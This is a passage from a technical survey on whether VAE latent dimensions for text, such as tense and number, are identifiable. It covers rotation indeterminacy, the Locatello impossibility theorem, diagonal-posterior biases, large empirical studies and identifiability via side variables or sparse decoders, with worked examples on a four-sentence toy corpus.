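|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 50% |
| 18° | 90% | 60% |
| 45° | 75% | 75% |
| 72° | 60% | 90% |
| 90° | 50% | 100% |

A rotation of 90 degrees makes $u_1$ equal to $z_2$, which is a harmless reordering. As the rotation goes from 0 to 90 degrees, the accuracy for tense falls continuously from 100% to 50%, while the sentences stay the same. If dimension 1 of a VAE trained on this corpus predicts tense 90% of the time, that accuracy is a property of the trained model. Another model can fit the corpus just as well with a dimension 1 that predicts tense 60% of the time.

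Rotating the latent axes can also leave the VAE's training objective unchanged. In the first section, the encoder gave "The dogs barked" a posterior with mean $(0.8,0.8)$ and a standard deviation of 0.6 in both dimensions. After the 45-degree rotation, the mean is $(1.13,0)$ and the standard deviations are the same. The KL term is 0.83 in the first dimension and 0.19 in the second, which still adds up to 1.02, so the objective stays at about $-1.46$. The objective is exactly unchanged here because the posterior has the same standard deviation in both dimensions. A diagonal posterior with unequal standard deviations does depend on the axes.

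Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, turn this into a test for any conclusion drawn from a latent code. They imagine two laboratories that fit equivalent models to the same unlimited data. A conclusion follows from the data only if both laboratories reach it. Traversals, in which a researcher changes one dimension and decodes the result, generally fail this test. Suppose each laboratory starts from the mean code of "The dogs barked" and lowers dimension 1 by 1.6. With the original axes, $(0.8,0.8)$ becomes $(-0.8,0.8)$, which decodes to "The dogs bark", so only the tense changes. With the rotated axes, $(1.13,0)$ becomes $(-0.47,0)$, which decodes to "The dog barks", so both tense and number change.

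Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that traversals agree for every starting point, dimension and step size only if the two codes differ by a constant shift. A standard normal prior rules out any nonzero shift, because it would move the mean away from 0. Requiring all traversals to agree is strict, since even two codes that differ only in the order of their dimensions fail the requirement. The looser claim that some dimension changes only the tense would still hold after a reordering, but not after the rotation.

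### Why a non-Gaussian prior does not help

The rotation works because the standard normal distribution is the same in every direction. In linear models, choosing independent variables with a differently shaped distribution solves this problem. Factor analysis, an older method, models the data as $x=Bz+\varepsilon$, where $B$ is a matrix and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. With standard normal factors $z$, it has the same rotation problem as the VAE. Independent component analysis (ICA), which separates mixed signals into their sources, also assumes linear mixing but requires the sources to be independent and non-Gaussian. The data then determine the sources up to order and scale.

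A theorem by Xi and Bloem-Reddy shows why this depends on linearity. A change to the latent code is undetectable only if the model's assumptions allow both the resulting prior and a decoder that compensates for the change. In linear ICA, the non-Gaussian prior excludes rotations and the linear decoder excludes curved maps, so only reordering and rescaling remain. A neural decoder can also compensate for curved maps, which leaves the question of whether a curved map can mix the dimensions without changing a non-Gaussian prior.

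Suppose the latent vector $z$ has at least two dimensions and its density is a product of one-dimensional densities, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that there are then infinitely many invertible maps $f$ from the latent space to itself for which $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, yet every dimension of $f(z)$ depends on every dimension of $z$. Formally, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j\neq 0$ for all $i$ and $j$ almost everywhere.

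The proof builds $f$ in four steps:

1. Replace each $z_i$ by $F_i(z_i)$, where $F_i$ is its cumulative distribution function. This is the value's percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1. The results are independent and uniformly distributed.
2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal's cumulative distribution function, to each dimension. The results are independent standard normal variables.
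3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix $A$ (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The distribution is still standard normal, but every dimension is now a mixture of all the others.
4. Undo the first two steps by applying $\Phi$ and then $F_i^{-1}$ to each dimension. Every dimension gets its original distribution back. They also stay independent, because each of these functions acts on one dimension at a time.

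Written as one formula, the map is

$$f_i(z)=F_i^{-1}\Big(\Phi\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(F_j(z_j)\big)\Big)\Big).$$

By the chain rule, $\partial f_i/\partial z_j$ equals $A_{ij}$ times the slopes of increasing functions, so it is non-zero wherever $A_{ij}$ is. For a vector $v$ of length 1, the reflection $A=I-2vv^{\top}$ has no zero entries as long as no $v_i$ is $0$ or $\pm1/\sqrt2$, because its diagonal entries are $1-2v_i^2$ and its off-diagonal entries are $-2v_iv_j$. Locatello and colleagues set $v_1^2$ to any number between 0 and 1/2 and divide the remaining $1-v_1^2$ equally among the other squared entries, which gives an infinite family of such matrices.

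If the decoder for the new code $\hat z=f(z)$ first computes $f^{-1}(\hat z)$ and then proceeds as before, the new code has the same prior and produces the same distribution of sentences. A code that is disentangled with respect to $z$ is entangled with respect to $\hat z$, and the sentences provide no evidence that $z$, rather than $\hat z$, represents the true factors.

In the four-sentence corpus, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be uniform between $-1$ and 1, with their signs still determining tense and number. The codes then fill a square, and rotating it directly by 45 degrees would change the prior by turning the square into a diamond. The four-step map preserves the uniform prior because it converts the codes to a normal distribution before the 45-degree rotation and converts them back afterwards. It takes the point $(0.5,0.5)$ first to $(0.67,0.67)$, then to $(0.95,0)$, and finally to $(0.66,0)$.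 The one-dimensional steps never change a sign, so each new dimension again predicts each property with 75% accuracy, and the uniform prior rules out none of the mixing that the normal prior allowed.

### The earlier result on nonlinear ICA

Similar results were known long before text VAEs. Nonlinear ICA assumes that independent variables $s$ produce the data through an unknown smooth and invertible function, $x=f(s)$, and tries to recover $s$ from $x$. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that this problem always has infinitely many solutions if $f$ is otherwise unrestricted. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the idea to a construction Darmois published in 1952.

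For two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, the construction replaces $x_2$ by its percentile among all cases with the same $x_1$,

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2\mid x_1=\xi_1).$$

Height and weight are correlated, but a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, because it is uniformly distributed at every height. Height and this percentile are therefore two independent components that together determine both measurements. The same is true of weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight. It is also true of a suitable combination of height and weight, paired with a person's weight percentile among people with the same value of that combination. Independence alone gives no reason to prefer one pair over another.

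Locatello and colleagues proved their theorem only for priors with independent dimensions, though they expected it to extend to others. Khemakhem and colleagues derive the extension from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's theorem that, for any random vector, some transformation $g$ turns it into independent standard normal variables. Applying $g$, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix $M$, and then applying $g^{-1}$ gives $g^{-1}(Mg(z))$, which has the same distribution as $z$, whatever that distribution is. Allowing tense and number to be correlated in the prior therefore does not determine the axes either.

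Accounts of what the 2019 theorem added differ partly in emphasis. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe it as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the earlier results and say their main novelty is the explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other. This construction suits VAEs, which usually fix the prior in advance, because it shows that the entangled alternative has the same prior.

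Some of these alternatives do more damage than a rotation. In the four-sentence corpus with its standard normal prior, leave $z_2$ as it is and reverse the sign of $z_1$ whenever $z_2$ is negative:

$$w_1=z_1\cdot\operatorname{sign}(z_2),\qquad w_2=z_2.$$

Since $z_1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, $w_1$ is still standard normal and independent of $w_2$. The sign of $w_1$ now encodes match, and the sign of $w_2$ still encodes number. Neither dimension alone predicts tense better than chance. A linear classifier could still read tense from the whole code after a rotation, but it can't after this change. The past-tense sentences now form two clusters at opposite corners of a square, with means of about $(0.8,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,-0.8)$, and no straight line separates them from the present-tense sentences. So the sentences do not determine whether the code is explicit for tense, let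 alone which dimension encodes it.

The map's discontinuity at $z_2=0$ is weak grounds for preferring the original axes. A network built from smooth functions could only approximate the decoder that undoes the map, but the original decoder also has to switch abruptly at $z_2=0$, from singular to plural.

### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled codes without supervision is impossible for arbitrary models. They say it may still be possible in practice, because the processes behind real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem assumes no such structure and places no limits on the decoder. To get around it, a method needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the preferred solution must be the true one for the data at hand. In the uneven version of the corpus, for example, a preference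 for independent factors leads to number and match, which is correct only if those factors produced the sentences.

More data cannot replace such a preference. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the result holds even with infinite data.

"Completely entangled" requires only that every derivative be non-zero, so even a one-degree rotation qualifies. In the corpus, dimension 1 would still predict tense with 99.4% accuracy after such a rotation, and nobody editing sentences would notice the change. But the same family of solutions includes the 45-degree rotation, and the distribution of sentences gives no basis for choosing between them.

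The theorem also shows only that entangled alternatives exist, not how likely training is to reach one, and a particular network may be unable to represent the decoder that a particular $f$ requires. Rotations are the hardest alternatives to dismiss for these reasons, because a change to one matrix can absorb them. Locatello and colleagues studied what happens in practice using more than 12,000 models of images. Practical results also depend on the details of the VAE's objective.

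Once training ends, a model's axes are fixed, and we can use labelled sentences to test whether dimension 3 predicts tense. The theorem doesn't apply to such claims about one trained model, but it does apply to two further claims: that dimension 3 is a factor of the process that produced the text, and that anyone who fits the same corpus equally well will find such a dimension.

Known methods for identifying latent variables add information or restrict the model. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) calls the recovery of all latent variables fundamentally ill-posed without such measures, which include restricting the class of functions or using data from several distributions. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* requires that every combination of factor values be possible and that different factors have perpendicular effects on the data, instead of assuming that the factors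 are independent. A restriction can also be too weak to support a claim about one dimension. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) allows only functions that preserve angles and obtains a solution in two dimensions that is unique only up to a rotation.

The impossibility argument changes the code and the decoder but does not depend on any property of $x$, so it applies to sentences as well as to images. Proofs of identifiability, however, usually assume that different codes produce different outputs, apart from noise. The four-sentence corpus violates this assumption because a whole quadrant of codes produces the same sentence.

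## Which axes training selects in practice

The impossibility theorem compares models by how well they fit the distribution of sentences. VAE training maximises this fit only indirectly, through $\mathcal{L}$. The encoder's Gaussian has to be diagonal, so rotating the latent axes can change the gap between $\mathcal{L}$ and the log-probability of the data. Two models that fit a corpus equally well can therefore differ in $\mathcal{L}$, and training favours the one with the higher value.

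### How a diagonal posterior breaks the tie

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that rotating the latent axes would not change the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ if the encoder could output any Gaussian. Restricting the encoder to a diagonal covariance removes this symmetry. They assume that researchers adopted this restriction for computational convenience, which is why the title includes "by Accident".

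Some of the symmetry can remain when the exact posterior is itself a diagonal Gaussian, a case Kumar and Poole (2020) consider in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*. If the posterior's variances all differ, only reordering the dimensions or flipping their signs leaves the objective unchanged. Dimensions with equal variances can also be rotated into one another without changing the objective, as in the 45-degree rotation of the four-sentence corpus. Kumar and Poole also trained small VAEs on two-dimensional data generated from two factors with effects of different sizes. Among the runs with a diagonal posterior, those with the highest objective all learned the same axes, up to order and sign.

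### Why noise favours perpendicular effects

Rolínek and colleagues start from an observation familiar to practitioners, that the dimensions of a trained VAE tend to split into two groups. An active dimension has a posterior variance far below 1, so the encoder places each input precisely along it. (This is stricter than the sense of "active" used for Optimus, where the mean code only has to vary a little.) A passive dimension has a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every input, and the decoder ignores it. Passive dimensions add almost nothing to the KL term. For active dimensions, the term is large mainly because of $-\log\sigma_j^2$, which grows as the variance shrinks, so it in effect limits their total precision.

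The noise in the sampled codes causes reconstruction errors. If the noise is small, the decoder is roughly linear around the mean code. Let $c_j$ be the change in the output per unit of dimension $j$. These vectors are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian matrix $J$. For noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $\sigma_j^2$ in dimension $j$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J\varepsilon\rVert^2=\sum_j\sigma_j^2\,\lVert c_j\rVert^2 .$$

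With a fixed precision budget, it is best to give the least noise to the dimensions with the largest effects. The remaining error then depends on the product of the column lengths $\lVert c_j\rVert$. Rotating the latent axes changes these lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span. The product is at least this volume, and equals it only when the columns are perpendicular. The noise therefore pushes the decoder towards dimensions with perpendicular effects.

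Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns a code $(x,y)$ into the three numbers $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3. If the two noise variances must multiply to 1, the smallest possible error is $2\sqrt{50\cdot3}\approx24.5$. After a 45-degree rotation of the code, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, and a slight rotation of the code that made them perpendicular would lower the error to about 23.2.

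Their theorem also covers nonlinear decoders, but it is idealised. It assumes squared error, holds the reconstruction from the mean code fixed, and optimises the rotation separately at each data point, whereas a real network must produce all the rotations with one set of weights.

*Don't Blame the ELBO!* (2019) proves that a linear VAE recovers the individual components of principal component analysis (PCA), while a plain linear autoencoder recovers only the space they span. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) derives that a VAE's decoder lines up the directions of largest variance with the latent axes. A nonlinear VAE does something similar around each data point.

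Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by letting the encoder output a full covariance matrix instead of a diagonal one. They used a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β, on dSprites, a set of simple images of shapes with known position, size and rotation. With the full matrix, the average disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12 out of 1, and the decoder's distance from perpendicularity rose from 0.76 to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder.

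### Independent mechanism analysis

Researchers in nonlinear ICA have proposed the same preference as an assumption about how data are generated. Independent mechanism analysis assumes that each factor influences the data in a direction perpendicular to the influence of every other factor. The word "independent" refers to this geometric property, which is distinct from statistical independence.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, prove that VAE training includes this assumption in the limit of very little decoder noise. If the encoder is the best possible one for a decoder $f$, the objective approaches

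$$\log p_\theta(x)-\Big(\sum_k\log\Big\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}\Big\rVert-\log\lvert\det J\rvert\Big).$$

The bracket compares the product of the column lengths with the volume they span, as in the previous argument. It is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise. The proof requires an invertible Gaussian decoder with as many outputs as latent dimensions, but real decoders rarely have equal numbers of the two. In experiments on synthetic data and images, Reizinger and colleagues found that VAEs recovered the true factors when those factors had perpendicular effects. When the effects are not perpendicular, the same penalty favours the wrong axes.

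### Principal axes and linguistic properties

The uneven version of the four-sentence corpus shows how this can happen when a linear VAE has to reproduce tense and number, each coded as $-1$ or $1$, with squared error. Both values have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $0.8-0.2=0.6$. The principal axes are their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$.

| Sentence | Frequency | Tense | Number | Sum axis | Difference axis |
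|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog barks | 40% | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| The dog barked | 10% | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| The dogs bark | 10% | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| The dogs barked | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The sum axis has variance $0.8\times2=1.6$ and the difference axis has variance $0.2\times2=0.4$. Neither axis corresponds to a single linguistic property. For example, moving from one end of the sum axis to the other turns "The dog barks" into "The dogs barked", which changes both tense and number.

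The penalty from independent mechanism analysis measures how strongly training favours the sum and difference axes. With independent latent dimensions of variance 1 and negligible noise, a decoder with columns $(0.95,0.32)$ and $(0.32,0.95)$ reproduces the correlation of 0.6. Its first dimension mostly changes tense, and its second mostly changes number. Each column has length 1, but the parallelogram they span has area 0.8, so the penalty is $-\ln0.8\approx0.22$ nats per sentence. The decoder for the sum and difference axes has columns $(0.89,0.89)$ and $(0.45,-0.45)$. It fits the data equally well, and its penalty is zero because the columns are perpendicular. Training therefore favours these axes, which mix tense and number.

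If the code has only one dimension, it keeps the sum of tense and number. That leaves a squared error of 0.4, while keeping only tense would leave $1-0.6^2=0.64$, the part of number that tense cannot predict. The sum carries 0.8 bits about each property and predicts each correctly 90% of the time, so someone who tested the dimension only for tense could easily mistake it for a tense dimension.

A second dimension does not always help. In a linear VAE, the squared length of a decoder column is the variance along its principal axis minus the decoder's noise variance (Allen, 2024, *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*). If the noise variance is 0.5, the variance along the difference axis is below that, and the model drops the axis. Raising the weight on the KL term has the same effect as assuming more noise, so it can also reduce a two-dimensional code to the sum.

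In the even corpus, tense and number are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Every rotation of the axes is therefore equally good, and the random starting point determines which one training reaches. This is why Allen's proof that a linear VAE identifies the true components requires their effects to differ in size.

These results also depend on how we represent the sentences. If the linear VAE has to reproduce the words of the even corpus, with each word as a separate 0-or-1 output, the first principal axis has variance 0.65 and its sign gives the number. The second has variance 0.38 and its sign gives the tense. Number comes first because it changes the noun and, in the present tense, the verb, while tense changes only the verb. Training would then select the axes a linguist wants, but only because English past-tense verbs like "barked" have the same form in the singular and the plural.

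The independent prior is partly responsible for the failure on the uneven corpus. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* replaces independence with the condition that every combination of factor values can occur. Tense and number meet this condition, but their sum and difference do not, because whenever one is at an extreme, the other is zero. The theorem is for continuous factors, so it does not strictly apply to four sentences, and a standard VAE has an independent prior anyway.

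### Decoders that predict words

Rolínek and colleagues' argument measures errors by squared distance, but text decoders use cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of each correct word. *Latent Space Cartography* (2019) notes that text has no natural smooth distance for such arguments, since edit distance changes in jumps and does not track meaning. It proposes comparing an autoregressive decoder's word probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

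Several papers extend the argument to other losses. *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* (2020) derives perpendicular effects for any smooth local measure of distance between outputs, and identifies the diagonal posterior as the key condition. *A Generalised Linear Model Framework for β-Variational Autoencoders* (2020) covers a broad family of output distributions and adds error bounds for the linear approximation. Kumar and Poole start from the second derivatives of the log-probability, which exist for text decoders too. Allen gives an exact version of their relation. If the encoder could use any covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$, the best one would satisfy

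$$\Sigma_x^{-1}=I-\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\nabla_z^2\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big].$$

A diagonal encoder can match this only if the average matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, meaning that changing one dimension does not, on average, change another's effect on the log-probability of the sentence.

For a decoder that predicts words, we can work out this matrix. Let $\pi_t$ be the vector of probabilities for the word at position $t$, given the correct preceding words, and let $J_t$ contain the effects of the latent dimensions on the scores that the softmax function turns into those probabilities. If the scores are roughly linear in $z$, then

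$$\nabla_z^2\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\approx-\sum_t J_t^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(\pi_t)-\pi_t\pi_t^{\top}\big)J_t .$$

This replaces ordinary perpendicularity with a version that weights each position by how uncertain the next word is, so a position where the next word is almost certain contributes almost nothing. In the four-sentence corpus, the decoder can infer the verb's agreement from the noun, so number affects only the choice between "dog" and "dogs", and tense affects only the choice of verb form. Each accounts for one choice between two equally likely words, so number loses the advantage it had under squared error, and the axes can rotate freely again.

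Training with cross-entropy therefore still favors particular axes, though not necessarily the same ones. The preference may also be weak in text models. A dimension with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 adds about 2.3 nats to the KL term if its codes follow the prior, which is more than the KL term of 2 for the whole code in Bowman and colleagues' sentence VAE. Allen's relation does not require small noise, but with a wide posterior it constrains only an average over many different codes. The experiments by Rolínek and colleagues, Kumar and Poole, and Allen use images and synthetic data, so they do not show how strong this preference is in a text decoder.

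### The 12,000-model study

Locatello and colleagues followed their theorem with a large test of what unsupervised training achieves in practice. They took six VAE methods, each with its own way of encouraging disentanglement:

- β-VAE increases the weight on the KL term.
- AnnealedVAE gradually raises the amount of information the code may carry.
- FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between dimensions.
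- DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II penalise correlations between dimensions, in the mean codes and the sampled codes respectively.

Locatello and colleagues trained each method at six regularisation strengths, with 50 seeds per setting, on seven image data sets with known factors, producing more than 12,000 models. All the models had the same network architecture, ten latent dimensions and a diagonal Gaussian posterior. The researchers evaluated them with six disentanglement scores.

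The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. Seeds mattered enough that a run with a poor setting often scored higher than one with a good setting. No method was consistently best across data sets and scores.

With most of the methods, stronger regularisation generally made the dimensions of the sampled codes less correlated but those of the mean codes more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between mean codes. Researchers usually analyse mean codes, so a low dependence penalty during training is poor evidence that the dimensions they examine are independent.

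Someone with an unlabelled corpus would need a way to recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tried reconstruction error, the KL term, the training objective and an estimate of dependence between dimensions, and none reliably tracked the disentanglement scores. They also tested whether good settings carry over from labelled data. They chose the method and strength with the highest score for one seed, then compared a model trained with that setting and another seed against a randomly chosen model. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with more than 14,000 models and an eighth data set of real images of a robotic arm. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well as the random model.

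| Setting transferred to | 2019 study | 2020 extension |
|---|---|---|
| same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The first row requires labels for the data set of interest. Without those labels, choosing a setting this way was only slightly better than choosing at random. The extension reported the same 37% and 59% for explained variance.

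Results varied between seeds even though all of these models had the diagonal posterior that is supposed to select the axes. Kumar and Poole suggest that this may be because some runs stop short of the best objective, because the data sets are finite, or because harmless changes in the code affect the scores. Allen points out that the diagonal posterior constrains the decoder only on average and only where the encoder places its codes.

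### Evidence since 2019

Later experiments support the claim that the diagonal posterior matters. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* replaced it in a β-VAE with a normalizing flow, a network that can represent much more complicated distributions, and changed nothing else in the model or its training. Over ten seeds, a common measure of modularity fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of images of coloured objects. The new posterior could match the independent prior better, so the scores should have risen if independence were the main cause of disentanglement. However, the original β-VAE's scores on 3DShapes varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

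Other measurements show how incomplete the effect is. *From Core to Detail* (2026) computes the gap between the column lengths of a decoder's Jacobian and the volume the columns span, which is the penalty from independent mechanism analysis divided by the number of dimensions. A decoder whose Jacobian columns were all perpendicular would score 0. A β-VAE with 32 dimensions scored 0.50 and an AnnealedVAE 0.77. In the two-dimensional example above, the decoder that mostly separated tense from number scored 0.11 by the same measure. However, changing a column's length doesn't change the score, so dimensions that barely affect the output count as much as important ones.

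The data also affect which axes training selects. Allen cites a 2021 study by Zietlow and colleagues in which perturbing the data could disrupt disentanglement. This fits an account in which the axes depend on how much each factor changes the output. In images of simple shapes, for instance, moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it, which helps separate position from size.

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) bases a method for choosing models without labels on this account, arguing that perpendicular effects give each data set its own identifiable set of axes. In their 2020 extension, Locatello and colleagues say the method may help to find stable settings, but they still call unsupervised model selection unsolved. Even stable axes would not show that a dimension encodes one linguistic property. On the uneven corpus,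 every well-trained linear VAE would find the sum and difference axes, so none would have a dimension for tense.

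## Assumptions that make latent factors identifiable, and whether text meets them

Reproducible latent axes are useful to a linguist only if they match the factors that generated the text. To guarantee a match, researchers assume that the true generating process belongs to a restricted family of models and prove that this family is identifiable. If the assumption is false for language, training may still produce the same axes each time, but the proof no longer guarantees that they match the true factors.

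### Text with a known genre or date

Khemakhem and colleagues showed that a VAE can become identifiable if each observation comes with a second observed variable $u$, such as a class label or a time index. For text, $u$ could be the genre or the date of publication. Their model, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), gives each value of $u$ its own prior:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

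Here $T_{ij}$ is a function of the latent value, $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ is its weight in genre $u$, $Q_i$ is a base density shared by all genres, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to 1. If the prior is Gaussian and only the variances change with genre, the only function needed is $z_i^2$, so $k=1$. If the means change as well, $z_i$ is also needed, so $k=2$. Because the prior is a product over dimensions, the dimensions are independent within each genre, though they may be correlated across the corpus.

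Two genres are enough to exclude rotations. Suppose the factors behind the four-sentence corpus have the identity matrix as their covariance in one genre and $\operatorname{diag}(4,1)$ in another. After the 45-degree rotation from before, the covariance of $u_1$ and $u_2$ is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$. In the first genre this is zero, so the rotation can't be detected. In the second it is $(1-4)/2=-1.5$, which violates the model's assumption that the dimensions are uncorrelated in each genre. For a rotation by any angle $\alpha$, the covariance in the second genre is $-1.5\sin2\alpha$. This is zero only when $\alpha$ is a multiple of 90 degrees, and those rotations only reorder the dimensions or flip their signs.

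Curved maps are harder to exclude. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, give a general account of results that rely on an observed attribute, including iVAE. Their central quantity is the attribute potential, the difference between the log-densities of the latent variables under two attributes. Two models that fit every observed attribute equally well differ by a transformation that preserves these potentials. In the two-genre example the potential is

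$$\log p(z\mid\text{genre 2})-\log p(z\mid\text{genre 1})=\tfrac38 z_1^2-\ln2,$$

which does not involve $z_2$ at all. Consider keeping $z_1$ and reversing the sign of $z_2$ whenever $z_1$ is negative. Both genres keep their distributions, but the sign of the second dimension now encodes match instead of number.

A smooth decoder cannot compensate for that abrupt reversal, but it can compensate for some smooth mixing of the dimensions. If the second genre had variances 4 and 2, the potential would be $\tfrac38z_1^2+\tfrac14z_2^2$ plus a constant, which stays the same along ellipses. Codes can move along these ellipses, faster where codes are rarer, without changing the distribution in either genre. A third genre with a different pattern of variances adds a second potential, which is constant along different curves. Together the two potentials determine both $z_1^2$ and $z_2^2$, so a smooth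 map can only flip signs or reorder the dimensions.

This matches the condition in Khemakhem and colleagues' theorem, which needs $nk+1$ distinct values of $u$ whose weights $\lambda$ differ in linearly independent ways, so two factors with changing variances need three genres. Under some further smoothness conditions, the theorem then recovers the factors up to permutation and one-dimensional maps. The main exception is a Gaussian prior whose means change while its variances stay fixed. If the second genre shifts the mean of $z$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the rotated model has mean $(0.71,-0.71)$ and its dimensions remain independent.

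In simulations with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, the variables iVAE recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE trained on the same data did not recover them well.

The number of conditions required is a practical problem for text. A 32-dimensional code whose means and variances both vary needs 65 genres, and LlaMaVAE's 768 dimensions would need 1,537. Dates supply more conditions than genres do, but they don't help identify a property whose distribution is the same every month. The decoder must also work identically in every genre, because $u$ influences the words only through $z$. If reviewers call food "tasty" and films "thrilling", $z$ has to encode that difference.

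Willetts and Paige (2021) point out in *I Don't Need u* that the recovered factors depend on the choice of side variable $u$, so a model trained with genres may recover different factors from one trained with dates. They also trained image models that learned their own clusters instead of receiving labels. Across seeds, their codes were as consistent as iVAE's, and both were only slightly more consistent than an ordinary VAE's. Consistency across seeds is therefore weak evidence that the side variable has led a model to the true factors.

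Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, drop the assumption about the form of the prior and assume instead that each observed class affects only some of the latent variables. Suppose fiction affects tense and person, while instructions affect person and mood (whether a verb is a command, for example). Comparing the two separates tense and mood from each other and from person. With enough such contrasts, their theorem recovers every class-dependent variable up to permutation and one-dimensional maps. If only some variables have a suitable contrast, the guarantee still covers those. The theorem also requires the latent variables to be independent once the class is known, as "wings" and "feathers" might be among birds. Language often violates this. A past-tense verb and the word "yesterday" tend to occur together even within one genre, so any factor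 that governs time adverbs would remain correlated with tense.

### Words that depend on few factors

Another way to fix the axes is to limit how many factors affect each part of the data. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, developed a sparse VAE for tables in which each column has a fixed meaning, such as the count of a particular word. For document $i$ and word $j$, the model is

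$$x_{ij}\sim\mathcal N\big(f_\theta(w_j\odot z_i)_j,\ \sigma_j^2\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $w_j$ is a mask, and if its entry for a factor is zero, that factor cannot affect word $j$. A prior on the masks pushes most entries towards zero.

The identifiability proof assumes that each factor has at least two anchor features, which depend on that factor alone and respond to it in the same way. The anchors need not be known in advance. Under further conditions, two anchors for the same factor have a larger covariance with each other than with other features, so they can be identified from unlimited data. The anchors then determine the factors up to permutation and one-dimensional maps. The factors may be correlated, as long as each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other. In Moran and colleagues' example of news articles about sports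 and politics, this condition fails if every article about one topic also discusses the other.

Sparsity has a clear advantage over independence in the four-sentence corpus. The table lists which factors affect the count of each word under three descriptions of the same sentences.

| Word | Tense and number | Number and match | Tense and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | number | number | both |
| dogs | number | number | both |
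| barks | both | both | both |
| bark | both | both | both |
| barked | tense | both | tense |
| Total links | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Tense and number give the fewest links, however often each sentence occurs. Assuming sparsity therefore still leads to tense and number in the uneven corpus, where assuming independence leads to number and match. The correlation of 0.6 between tense and number is also within the theorem's limit.

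However, the anchor assumption itself fails. "Barked" is the only word that depends on tense alone. "Dog" and "dogs" depend on number alone, but the count of one rises when the other falls. In a larger vocabulary, even "barked" no longer depends on tense alone, because "barked" and "walked" also depend on the choice of verb. A count of past-tense endings could serve as an anchor, but someone would have to use knowledge of English grammar to choose it.

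Topics fit the assumption better, and the sparse VAE found topics in text. On word counts from about 10,000 computer science abstracts, one factor's strongest words included "policy", "planning" and "decision", and another's included "network", "bayesian" and "neural". The model also predicted held-out abstracts better than an ordinary VAE (negative log-likelihood 245.0 against 252.6). These abstracts have no known true factors, so recovery could be tested only on synthetic data. In that test, the sparse VAE recovered two factors correlated at 0.6 from seven features, even though no two features responded in exactly the same way. Over many such data sets, its recovery scores were stable up to a correlation of 0.4 between factors and then declined.

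Word counts also discard grammatical roles. "The cat chased the dogs" and "The dogs chased the cat" have the same counts but differ in subject number. Keeping the word order would not make the method work, because the third word has no fixed meaning across sentences.

### Style that affects less of the sentence than content

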